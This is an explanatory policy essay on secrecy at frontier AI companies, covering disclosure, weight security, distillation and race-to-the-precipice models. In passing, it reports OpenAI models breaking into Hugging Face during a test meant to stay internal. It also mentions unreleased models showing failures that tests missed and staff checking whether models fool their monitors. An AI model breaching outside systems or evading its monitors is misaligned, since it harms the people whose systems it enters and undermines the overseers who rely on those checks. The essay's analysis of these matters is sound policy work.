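# Secrecy in frontier AI development: its effects on safety and government awareness, and who should set the rules on disclosure and access

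## What frontier AI companies keep secret, and from whom

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Each of these companies usually has models that outsiders cannot use, and sometimes models that outsiders have not heard of. The company largely decides what outsiders learn about its models and when, though law plays a small but growing part. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, and found that most such measures were still voluntary.

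People disagree about whether this secrecy makes anyone safer. Supporters argue that it slows rogue development, in which an actor who is reckless, malicious or beyond any authority's reach builds dangerous AI. Critics respond that governments find out what AI can do too late to act. Either argument is hard to weigh without knowing what a company is hiding and from whom.

### From training run to public release

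GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a convenient model to follow, because parts of its life before release became public.

In a training run, computers adjust a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model does well at its training tasks. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Normally, only company staff know that a model exists while it is being trained. Outsiders may learn of the run well afterwards. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, posted on 21 September 2026, gave 28 August as the date the company began training an internal model whose first major result it had already announced.

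Staff then test the model internally, measuring what it can do and looking for unsafe behaviour. A few outsiders may join them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on abilities and safety tests that accompanied the model, includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) reported that the UK institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was then testing models for national security risks before release, under voluntary arrangements with the companies.

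Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, including AI research, whether or not the public can also use the model. It can start before testing ends and continues after release. Some researchers reserve the term for models that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) rejects that narrower definition because a model sold to the public may also be writing the code that trains its successor.

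On 1 August 2026, a month before Astra's release, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from an internal version of the model. According to a report relayed by Gizmodo, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spent part of the preceding week in Washington showing the model to federal officials. If the report is right, some of the executive branch saw Astra at work weeks before the public could try it. But a demonstration gives officials only limited knowledge of a model, because the company chooses what they see.

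According to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI first gave the model to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying users within days. The first step is an example of restricted access, in which a company lets only chosen users run a model and doesn't give them its weights. Paying customers don't get the weights either, and they learn little about how OpenAI built the model.

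The internal-to-public gap is the time between a capability first existing inside a company and the company publicly announcing it. The gap closes at the announcement, even if the company has not released the model.

### Six things to hide

The most concrete secret is a model's weights, which are stored in a file that a thief could copy. Method secrecy means hiding the algorithms, data and training techniques used to produce the weights. Capability secrecy means hiding that a model exists or what it can do. A company can also conceal how it uses a model internally, the results of its safety tests, and incidents in which a model did harm or nearly did.

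A company can publish a result in full and still not tell people with a direct interest what data its model was trained on. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion that carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with the whole argument and a version that a computer can check. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with a colleague at Anthropic, and the two had typed their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions. By his account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but gave no answer about training.

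When a company discloses an incident, it can also reveal what its unreleased models can do. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a widely used repository of AI models, during a test that should have stayed inside the company. One of them was "an even more capable pre-release model" that OpenAI did not name. When Gizmodo asked how this model related to another unreleased model, OpenAI did not reply.

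Internal uses are the hardest of the six for outsiders to observe because they involve no released product. Charnock and colleagues list what a developer could report about them: how long models run without human steering, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, which uses the company forbids, and whether staff have tried to make a model fool its monitors. Safeguards on internal models may also be weaker than those on public ones. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two AI researchers, told Fortune that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). This is a general statement with no count behind it, and outsiders could not easily make one.

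Companies sometimes volunteer such findings. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access while it wrote new tests and added monitoring. The Astra system card and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) both have sections on internal deployment.

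### Seven audiences

Each audience could use this information differently. Rival companies could copy it. Hostile foreign states could use it to steal or sabotage a model. The home executive, meaning the president or ministers and their defence and intelligence agencies, could prepare defences. A legislature could write laws, and a regulator could enforce them. Allied governments face many of the same risks as the home government but have less leverage over the company. The table below gives the main effect of withholding each item from each audience.

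| Audience | Weights | Methods | Capabilities | Internal uses | Safety test results | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival companies | Protects the product | Protects trade secrets | Hides the size of a lead | Hides where AI speeds up research | Removes pressure to match good practice | Leaves rivals to repeat the failure |
| Hostile foreign states | Prevents use of a stolen model | Slows imitation | Hides that there is something to steal | Hides targets for sabotage | Hides weak safeguards | Hides a working attack |
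| Public | Keeps the model closed | Prevents replication by scientists | Leaves no time to adapt | Hides how much work humans still review | Leaves only the company's assurance | Leaves victims without an explanation |
| Home executive | Makes the state a customer | Weakens forecasts of the next model | Delays defensive planning | Hides the pace of AI research | Removes a warning | Delays the response |
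| Legislature | Matters little for lawmaking | Matters little for most laws | Dates the law before it passes | Favours laws that start at release | Leaves voluntary promises untested | Removes evidence for or against a law |
| Regulators | Limits tests to the company's interface | Makes faults hard to trace | Obscures which rules apply | Prevents checks inside the company | Forces reliance on summaries | Prevents enforcement |
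| Allied governments | Deepens dependence on a foreign supplier | Hinders a domestic alternative | Puts them behind the home government | Hides a risk that starts abroad | Forces them to repeat tests | Leaves them to discover harm themselves |

"Secrecy" covers different policies, depending on what a company withholds and from whom. Few people in the debate object when a company keeps its weights from a foreign intelligence service, which is counter-espionage. A company that keeps an incident from its regulator is escaping oversight, and an argument for protecting weights does not justify that, even when the same company does both and gives the same reason.

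The cells are not fully independent, because anything a company tells the public also reaches its rivals and every foreign state. Tiered disclosure uses private reports to separate these audiences, giving different recipients different amounts of detail at different times. Charnock and colleagues favour summaries for the public and fuller accounts for regulators and trusted third parties. They think this would address most worries about trade secrets and security, but concede that the company would still risk the regulator disliking what it reads. A developer worried about that wants to keep its conduct secret from the state, so better protection against spies would not satisfy it.

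Secrets can also leak to competitors before the public learns of them. On 1 September 2026, before the public had heard anything, OpenAI heard rumours that competitors had resolved two Millennium Prize problems. By its own account, which Willison quotes, the rumours and a jump in its internal model's performance prompted it to try the model on every open problem in the set. It had its Navier–Stokes proof four days later.

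### Secrecy, security and restricted access

Secrecy, or control over what outsiders know, is different from security against theft, and a company can be good at one and bad at the other. In 2024, RAND, a research organisation, published a scale of five security levels for AI developers. The lowest is enough to stop hobby hackers, and the highest should stop the most capable attackers in the world, with measures comparable to those guarding nuclear weapons. Delaney and Acharya note that in 2025 Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with the second-lowest level.

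Past breaches have exposed both research methods and access to models. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, so xAI lost control over who could run them without anyone needing to copy the weights.

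Keeping a model secret may help protect it, since thieves are less likely to target something they have not heard of. But secrecy also keeps away people who could find security flaws. David Rein, of the independent evaluator METR, needed Anthropic to give him access before he could test some of its internal monitoring and security systems. He then spent three weeks attacking them and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues.

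Restricted access differs from other kinds of secrecy because a company can still publish a lot about the model. Anthropic, for example, published detailed test results for Claude Mythos Preview without making the model generally available. A company might restrict access to give defenders a head start on attackers, or to keep a useful research tool from its competitors. Delaney and Acharya expect this commercial motive to grow as models get better at AI research.

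### The olympiad model

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* reports what the company disclosed. The model solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points, in two sessions of four and a half hours without the internet or other tools. Three former olympiad medallists graded its proofs. OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning system that it had not trained specifically for the contest.

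Critics complained about the lack of information on the model's architecture, training data and costs, The Decoder reported. The public could not use the model either, and Delaney and Acharya wrote in late August that its release was still months away.

OpenAI kept its method secret and withheld access to the model, but anyone who read the news knew roughly what the model could do, at least in mathematics. Outsiders could not give it a new problem, so they had to rely on a test that OpenAI had run itself. The pattern continued the following February, when OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reported an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems.

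### The 722 manuscripts

The second case is much larger. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, by the internal model that had settled the Navier–Stokes problem. The model was still unreleased. A month earlier, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) had reported a similar case at Anthropic, where an unreleased research version of Claude made a major advance on work towards the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers.

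OpenAI's disclosure can be judged against a standard written a week earlier, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). AGMAI, an advisory group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, drew on more than 600 replies from the profession to write it. The group asked companies to publish, for each result, the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken, the estimated cost and the number of problems of similar difficulty the model had failed to solve. It also wanted the papers in a repository that no AI company controls.

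OpenAI met part of this. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the papers, computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs, and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, far short of one for each result. Instead of individual figures for computing use, it gave an average, equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. The repository was OpenAI's own, though the company said it was looking at alternatives hosted by mathematicians. OpenAI put the number of problems attempted at about 4,000, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release*, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. In the announcement, OpenAI identified the model only as "an internal frontier model".

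Publishing the papers exposed them to correction, and within a day OpenAI withdrew three of them over a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI and its advisers disagreed about access to the model. The advisers wanted AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models altogether, warning of "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field", as quoted by Constantin. OpenAI answered that it needed to keep evaluating internal models on mathematics to build better tools for scientists, and that it was working to release this one responsibly.

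The mathematicians' standard covers what mathematicians need, but a government would want to know other things, namely whether the model could break into a computer network, whether OpenAI's staff were using it to build its successor, and how it had behaved in safety tests. The October announcement covers none of this. For Astra, OpenAI addressed internal use and safety testing in the system card, which it published when it released the model. While a model stays unreleased, there is no release to prompt a system card.

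## The argument that concealment slows dangerous developers

In October 2026 OpenAI told the world what its unreleased mathematical model could do, and kept the model to itself. Defenders of this kind of withholding seldom set out their whole argument. Written out in order, it has five premises:

1. Disclosing a capability helps others to copy it.
2. Some of those who copy it would use it recklessly or maliciously.
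3. Concealment holds back those actors in particular.
4. The leading developer spends the time it gains on safety.
5. The gain exceeds the cost of keeping everyone else ignorant.

The conclusion follows only if all five premises are true. For example, a reader can agree that dangerous people copy from the leading companies and still reject secrecy because they think it would not stop them.

### Knowing that and knowing how

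Much of the vocabulary for this argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. In a data hazard, the danger comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an idea hazard, a general idea is dangerous even without the details. For example, merely demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will try to build one and succeed. An attention hazard arises when public discussion of the most potent ways to do harm helps someone pick them out from a huge number of options, even if every fact discussed was already in print.

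A model's weights and training code are data in this sense. OpenAI's olympiad announcement of July 2025 was closer to a pure idea. Rivals learned almost nothing about the method from it, but they did learn that a general-purpose model could solve olympiad problems. That gave any research director who had been unsure about the approach a reason to devote computing power to it.

Such a signal can also influence a leading company. Rumours that included no method helped prompt OpenAI to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, though the recent jump in its own model's performance was also a reason.

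*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, cites research suggesting that the 2020 release of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 sped up the spread of similar models, partly by revealing technical insights and partly through publicity.

One objection is that rivals would have made the discovery anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this counterfactual possession, meaning that a would-be attacker obtains the knowledge even if nobody publishes it. They also consider the attacker's capacity to absorb and apply what it reads. Given both factors, publication most helps groups that are skilled enough to use the research but not skilled enough to make the discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone".

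Which developers benefit from a disclosure depends on what is disclosed. A scientific insight helps strong laboratories that had narrowly missed it. Code helps weaker laboratories, because strong ones could reconstruct it from the paper. Model weights help people who could never afford the training run.

The reply was made in a well-known case in 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text-writing model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that researchers should consider all potential wrongdoers, including those much less able than the best, and that rebuilding a model from a published paper is easier than having the idea in the first place. They also reject "someone else will publish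 it soon" as an excuse, and argue that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

The argument that concealment slows dangerous developers is right as a guide to a rule for the whole field. It is less useful to a single company deciding alone, because that company cannot make its competitors keep quiet. If three companies reach a capability within a few months of each other and two announce it, the third gains almost nothing by staying silent.

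### Who counts as dangerous

The case for expecting misuse rests partly on the number of developers. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom warns that if enough competitors are close to the leading edge, at least one will probably proceed without adequate safeguards. Wasil and colleagues argue that even if nine in ten groups are careful, the careless tenth may be the most likely to build and release something dangerous, so publishing to everyone favours the incautious. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework covers negligent users as well as malicious ones.

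A capability can also reach dangerous developers through a respectable company that copies it first. If that company publishes the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the model. A small malicious group would probably get a frontier capability this way, since it could not afford a training run.

The argument assumes that the developer keeping the secret is the careful one. Wasil and colleagues concede that their case depends on the leading developers being relatively responsible. Those developers have a mixed record. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, belonged to OpenAI. A leading company can be careless, and secrecy then protects it.

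People who make this argument also tend to call developers "dangerous" when they are merely foreign or competing. A firm that copies a rival's model in breach of its terms of use has shown that it will break a contract. That doesn't show it would handle the copied model recklessly, though people often cite it as evidence that it would.

### Whether secrecy stops the right people

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has made the fullest case that concealment could slow dangerous developers. *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, argues for protecting both model weights and algorithmic secrets, the techniques behind a model. He argues that weights become critical once a model can do AI research, because a thief could use the stolen copy to develop its successor. Algorithmic secrets need protection years earlier, and he estimates that stealing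 them would help China as much as at least a tenfold increase in computing power.

He thinks companies could keep these secrets if they tried. Perhaps only dozens of people at a company need the details of any one breakthrough, few enough for the company to vet and monitor. Quantitative trading firms already guard strategies that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

Much of his own essay weakens his argument. It lists what intelligence agencies have done in ordinary times, including getting into an atomic weapons programme whose computers had no outside connection. He thinks protection against a determined state would require isolated data centres with military-grade guards, security clearances for researchers and extensive government help. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) similarly describes the necessary security as beyond anything yet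 seen.

Methods, which Aschenbrenner wants to protect first, are harder to protect than weights. A company can keep its weights in a few guarded places, but RAND notes in a follow-up to its work on weight security that insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

#### Theft, spying and staff

There is less public evidence of successful theft than the alarm about it suggests. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who says he assumes that China receives "nightly downloads" of all American AI research. Stronger evidence comes from the arrest, announced in 2024, of a Chinese national who had taken AI code from Google. Neither the OpenAI breach of 2023 nor the xAI leak of 2025 shows that anyone copied a frontier model's weights. But successful spies don't publicise their work, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that labs are secure.

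Departing employees leave even less trace, because they can remember a technique without stealing a file. Aschenbrenner imagines a Chinese laboratory offering one of them $100 million. This is plausible, but there is little public evidence of how much knowledge has reached reckless or hostile developers in this way.

#### Copying from outputs

The best-documented route is distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies do this legitimately with their own models to make cheaper versions. They can also distill a competitor's model without a break-in, by asking it millions of questions through its ordinary public service.

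Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. By October the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, put the total attributed to four firms at 44.8 million exchanges or more in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Anthropic later attributed 151 million exchanges to a single operation by Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news report.

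The NSA, CISA and FBI backed the accusation in a joint advisory (September 2026). They named six firms and described distillation as the core of their development strategy, carried out "likely with Chinese government awareness". Resellers known as transfer stations hid where the requests came from. The agencies concluded that distillation had made development significantly faster and cheaper, and that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

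These claims need some care because SCSP labels the exchange counts as allegations by the provider, and Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek had copied by mid-2025, although OpenAI didn't launch GPT-5 until August of that year. SCSP acknowledges real engineering gains in China and points out that benchmark scores can't separate home-grown progress from copied progress.

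If the accusations are broadly right, access to a strong model helps others imitate it. A company also gains little from keeping its methods secret once the model is on sale, since the copier doesn't need to see the algorithms or the weights. Keeping the model internal prevents this kind of copying, but only until release. SCSP relays a report that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within a day of its launch.

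#### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough measure of how long a lead lasts. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. In September, a Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware).

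The gap looks wider in hacking, the ability that most worries governments. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares scores on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. The UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

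These figures are all approximate. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era of models, so the measured lag depends on the tests chosen. The gap also narrowed and then widened again. On the Epoch index that SCSP charts, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about 26 points in September 2023, about 3 in January 2025 and about 9 in November 2025.

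More importantly, these estimates compare public models with each other, so they measure how quickly followers catch up when they can read the announcements and use the product. A defender of capability secrecy needs to know how long the same followers would take if they knew nothing about the leading model, which these estimates don't measure.

The evidence suggests that concealment slows some developers more than others. A small criminal or terrorist group has to wait until somebody publishes weights, so withholding them delays the group for as long as every capable developer withholds theirs. A state with a good intelligence service, the adversary Aschenbrenner cares about most, is the hardest to keep out. Secrecy reliably excludes academics, allied officials and small companies, who have no spies and mostly obey the terms of use.

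### A worked example of lead time

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how long secrecy could delay a rival. A developer reaches a new capability in month 0 but doesn't announce it until month 6. A rival that hears about the capability immediately can copy it in 8 months. If the rival hears nothing and follows its own plans, it reaches the capability in month 12.

Suppose the secret holds for six months. The rival could then switch to copying, but that would take eight months and finish in month 14, so it continues its own work and finishes in month 12. If the developer had announced at once, the rival could have finished in month 8. Six months of secrecy therefore delay the rival by four months. Four months of secrecy would have delayed it just as long, so the last two months added no delay.

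In general, if the developer stays silent for *s* months, copying takes *D* months after disclosure and unaided work takes *U* months, then

gain = the smaller of *s* and (*U* − *D*).

Suppose the secret has a 50% chance of holding and otherwise leaks on the first day. The expected gain is then ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2 months. This figure would change if the secret failed in a different way.

| What happens | Rival arrives | Gain from secrecy |
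|---|---|---|
| Developer announces at once | Month 8 | None |
| Secret holds for six months | Month 12 | 4 months |
| Secret leaks after two months | Month 10 | 2 months |
| Secret leaks at once, and the rival tries harder because it was secret | Month 7 | Minus 1 month |

The last row follows a warning in Bostrom's 2011 paper that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may infer that it is valuable and invest more in it. If the secret fails this way, the expected gain at even odds drops to a month and a half.

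The model also overstates the benefit of secrecy in one respect. By month 6 the rival has done half its work, and the announcement would probably help it finish the rest sooner, so 4 months is close to the longest delay that secrecy could cause.

The argument depends on the difference between 8 and 12, which is how much it helps a rival just to know that a result is possible. The difference might be large for a surprising result, because the rival would otherwise have spent its computing power elsewhere. It could be close to zero for the next step on a path that everyone is already following.

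### What the leader does with the time

Extra months reduce risk only if someone uses them well. Bostrom gives an example in a 2017 paper. Suppose that making an advanced system controllable takes six months of work, which can begin only once the system is finished. A developer with a large enough lead can stop and do the work. A developer with a close rival can't, because someone less careful would take the lead. A large lead also helps if safety reduces performance, since a developer far enough ahead could run a safe system even if it were a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

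Aschenbrenner similarly argues that a lead of one or two years leaves a reasonable margin to get safety right, while a lead of one or two months leaves none.

The benefit of secrecy may be narrow when Bostrom's case is compared with the invented example. A 6-month pause fits inside the rival's 8 months even with immediate disclosure, while a 15-month pause would be too long even for the 12 months available with secrecy. Secrecy changes the outcome only if the necessary work takes between 8 and 12 months, and nobody knows in advance how long it will take.

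The real leads are shorter. The 93-day lead over open-weight developers that Raschka reports would cover about half of Bostrom's pause, and those developers aren't the nearest competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic would each have to worry about the other first, because both had unreleased models making major mathematical advances in the late summer of 2026.

The more serious problem is that a leader can conceal its progress without pausing. A company that has hidden a strong model can use it to develop the next one. Bostrom's 2011 paper describes a military version of this problem. Information may leak faster as the technological gap grows, so a leader who races ahead could then end up no further in front, while everyone acquires more destructive weapons. A country that is already well ahead may do better to advance only as fast as it must to keep an acceptable lead. Applied to AI, this would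 mean combining secrecy with restraint, since a company that conceals its progress and accelerates gets little of the safety benefit.

Better protection against theft might even strengthen the incentive to race. *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that if models were impossible to steal, the first company or country to build a very powerful one could dominate the rest, so everyone would have more reason to invest and hurry. If theft were easy, nobody could keep that advantage. The post acknowledges that investors had just put $40 billion into OpenAI despite its weak security, which doesn't fit this argument. It also leaves out misuse, and grants that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who mainly fears misuse.

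*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that security good enough to stop a state would greatly slow safety research as well as capabilities research. Aschenbrenner accepts that security slows research but thinks it is worthwhile, because a country is better off keeping 90 per cent of its pace than having everything stolen. But he calls the situation a tragedy of the commons, because a company that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown alone may lose to one that doesn't. By his account, the leading company has a commercial reason to skimp on the security that would protect its lead, and it has the same reason to skip or shorten a pause.

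### Weighing the gain against the cost

The best defence of the last premise is that a company can later publish information it has withheld, but can't take back what it has published. Wasil and colleagues think this should count when a developer is deeply uncertain about the consequences. It's a good reason to hesitate before releasing weights, but a weaker one for hiding a capability for months, because the people who needed a warning can't get back the time they would have spent preparing.

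A warning helps defenders more against some threats than others. Shevlane and Dafoe compare AI with software flaws, where disclosure often favours defence because programmers can usually write a fix within weeks and send it out over the internet. Many misuses of AI have no such fix. Criminals have cloned a chief executive's voice to deceive an employee by telephone, for example, and nobody can patch people's habit of recognising one another by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

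They wrote in 2020, when fake text and cloned voices were among the main worries. Now that models can find software flaws, part of the problem is again one that defenders can act on. Delaney and Acharya therefore see the months before a public release as an "adaptation buffer", when security firms could use the new model to find and repair weaknesses. The buffer works only if defenders have the model and attackers don't, so keeping it secret from everyone would waste that time.

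Shevlane and Dafoe weigh only the effects on misuse, and explicitly set aside what openness contributes to science, the economy and public control over research. A capability could therefore fail their test and still be worth disclosing, so their framework alone cannot show that concealment is worthwhile overall.

Bostrom argues that excluding outside researchers could slow safety work more than it slows the rest of AI development. Developers find it easier to fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works, because performance failures show up sooner. Outside researchers may correct that bias, and may also care more about safety, which benefits everyone, than about one company's product. Bostrom also notes that openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI.

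An AI company's own judgement that a secret is worthwhile should also be treated with some scepticism, because the company keeps the commercial benefit while outsiders bear much of the harm of being unprepared. In his earlier paper, Bostrom observes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and he quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders whose power comes from knowing what others don't.

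The balance also depends on what the company is hiding. In his 2017 paper, Bostrom treats openness about safety techniques as plainly good, so long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He worries most about sharing source code and scientific methods, because this narrows the gap between competitors. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare, but in some models it makes the race worse. That preparation, he notes, requires openness only about a project's plans and capabilities, not about the technical detail that would let a competitor catch up.

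## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous

The lead-time example assumed that an announcement helps a rival catch up. Researchers have also modelled a danger that doesn't depend on technical help. A company that learns how far ahead or behind it is may take fewer safety precautions. If so, capability secrecy could make a race safer even when it doesn't slow anyone down.

### One race with one winner

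The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, *s*. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

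A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1 (full enmity).

Suppose two teams with full enmity know each other's capabilities, and one is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win by dropping its own just below 0.2. That would give it nearly a one-in-five chance of winning without a disaster, and it would take that chance because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety level to 0.3, where the follower could win only by giving up all precautions and causing a certain disaster. The leader then wins, with a 0.7 risk of disaster.

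In general, for a lead of Δ (delta),

leader's safety = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

Halving the enmity would double the leader's safety to 0.6 and cut the risk to 0.4, because the follower would then gain something by letting a careful rival win.

If neither team knows either team's capability, both choose the same safety level and each has an even chance of winning. A small cut in safety makes a team slightly more likely to win, but also makes disaster more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. With *n* teams, these effects balance at a safety level of μ / (*en*). For two teams with full enmity and μ = 1, that level is 0.5, so the risk of disaster is also 0.5.

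The 0.7 applies to one particular lead, while the 0.5 covers every possible pair of teams. A known lead of 0.6 would lower the risk to 0.4, less than the 0.5 under ignorance. To compare the cases fairly, the table uses the paper's formulas to average the risk over all possible leads. It also includes an intermediate case in which each team knows only its own capability.

| Two teams | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Both capabilities known |
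|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Full enmity, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team then can't tell whether cutting corners would save it from losing or endanger a win it already had. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams know they need to gamble, and the danger comes from races in which every team is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, even between very capable teams. Both kinds of race become less likely as μ, the importance of skill relative to corner-cutting, rises. With two teams, the chance that both are weak falls as 1/μ², but the chance of a close race falls only as 1/μ, so when μ is large, making capabilities public is more dangerous than letting each team know only its own.

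Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is safest depends mostly on the case of total ignorance, in which developers don't know even their own capability. They defended that case on the grounds that, when they wrote, nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Frontier developers now test their own models constantly, and no disclosure policy can restore that ignorance. Secrecy can at most hide their rivals' capability from them, which moves them from the last column of the table to the middle one. That move leaves the risk unchanged in the first row, lowers it by about 8 percentage points in the second and raises it by about 14 in the third.

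### Races that luck can decide

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They write about two states competing for a dangerous military technology, and keep the same ideas of capability, safety and enmity. If the two states' scores are *a* and *b*, then

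chance that the first state wins = exp(*ma*) / [exp(*ma*) + exp(*mb*)],

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is the race's decisiveness, or how much a small lead matters. A state with a score 0.3 higher than its rival's wins 57% of the time if *m* is 1, and 95% of the time if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win and the model turns into the earlier one.

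Revealing capabilities leads states to compete less if the gap between them is wide, but to cut corners if they are close. In the main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below 6, and more dangerous above it. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot and cutting corners does little to improve a state's chances. Two states that can see each other's capabilities then both restore their precautions quickly, while states that know only their own adjust more slowly.

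Openness may add little risk even in a very decisive race. With the same values of μ and enmity, the formulas in the 2013 paper give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are private or public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when competitors are confident about how to make progress, and low in the early stages of a field. They admit it is hard to measure, and without a figure for AI, their model can't show whether disclosure would help or hurt. In both models, the race also ends when somebody wins. AI companies compete over a series of releases, so a company that loses one round can usually enter the next and has less reason to stake everything on a single release.

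An extension of the basic model, in which the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, fits AI better because a trailing AI company can cause an accident by using powerful models internally. In this extension, states take fewer precautions and the risk rises, whatever they know about each other, because each benefits less from its own care.

### Companies that are already racing

A common reply is that disclosure can't speed up a developer that has already spent all the money it can raise and dropped every precaution it is willing to drop. Competitors may also learn of each other's progress through rumours and departing staff, in which case secrecy mainly keeps the public ignorant.

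The reply is partly right, but the companies still seem to have some precautions they could cut. Under more pressure, for example, OpenAI might not have suspended internal access to its long-task model.

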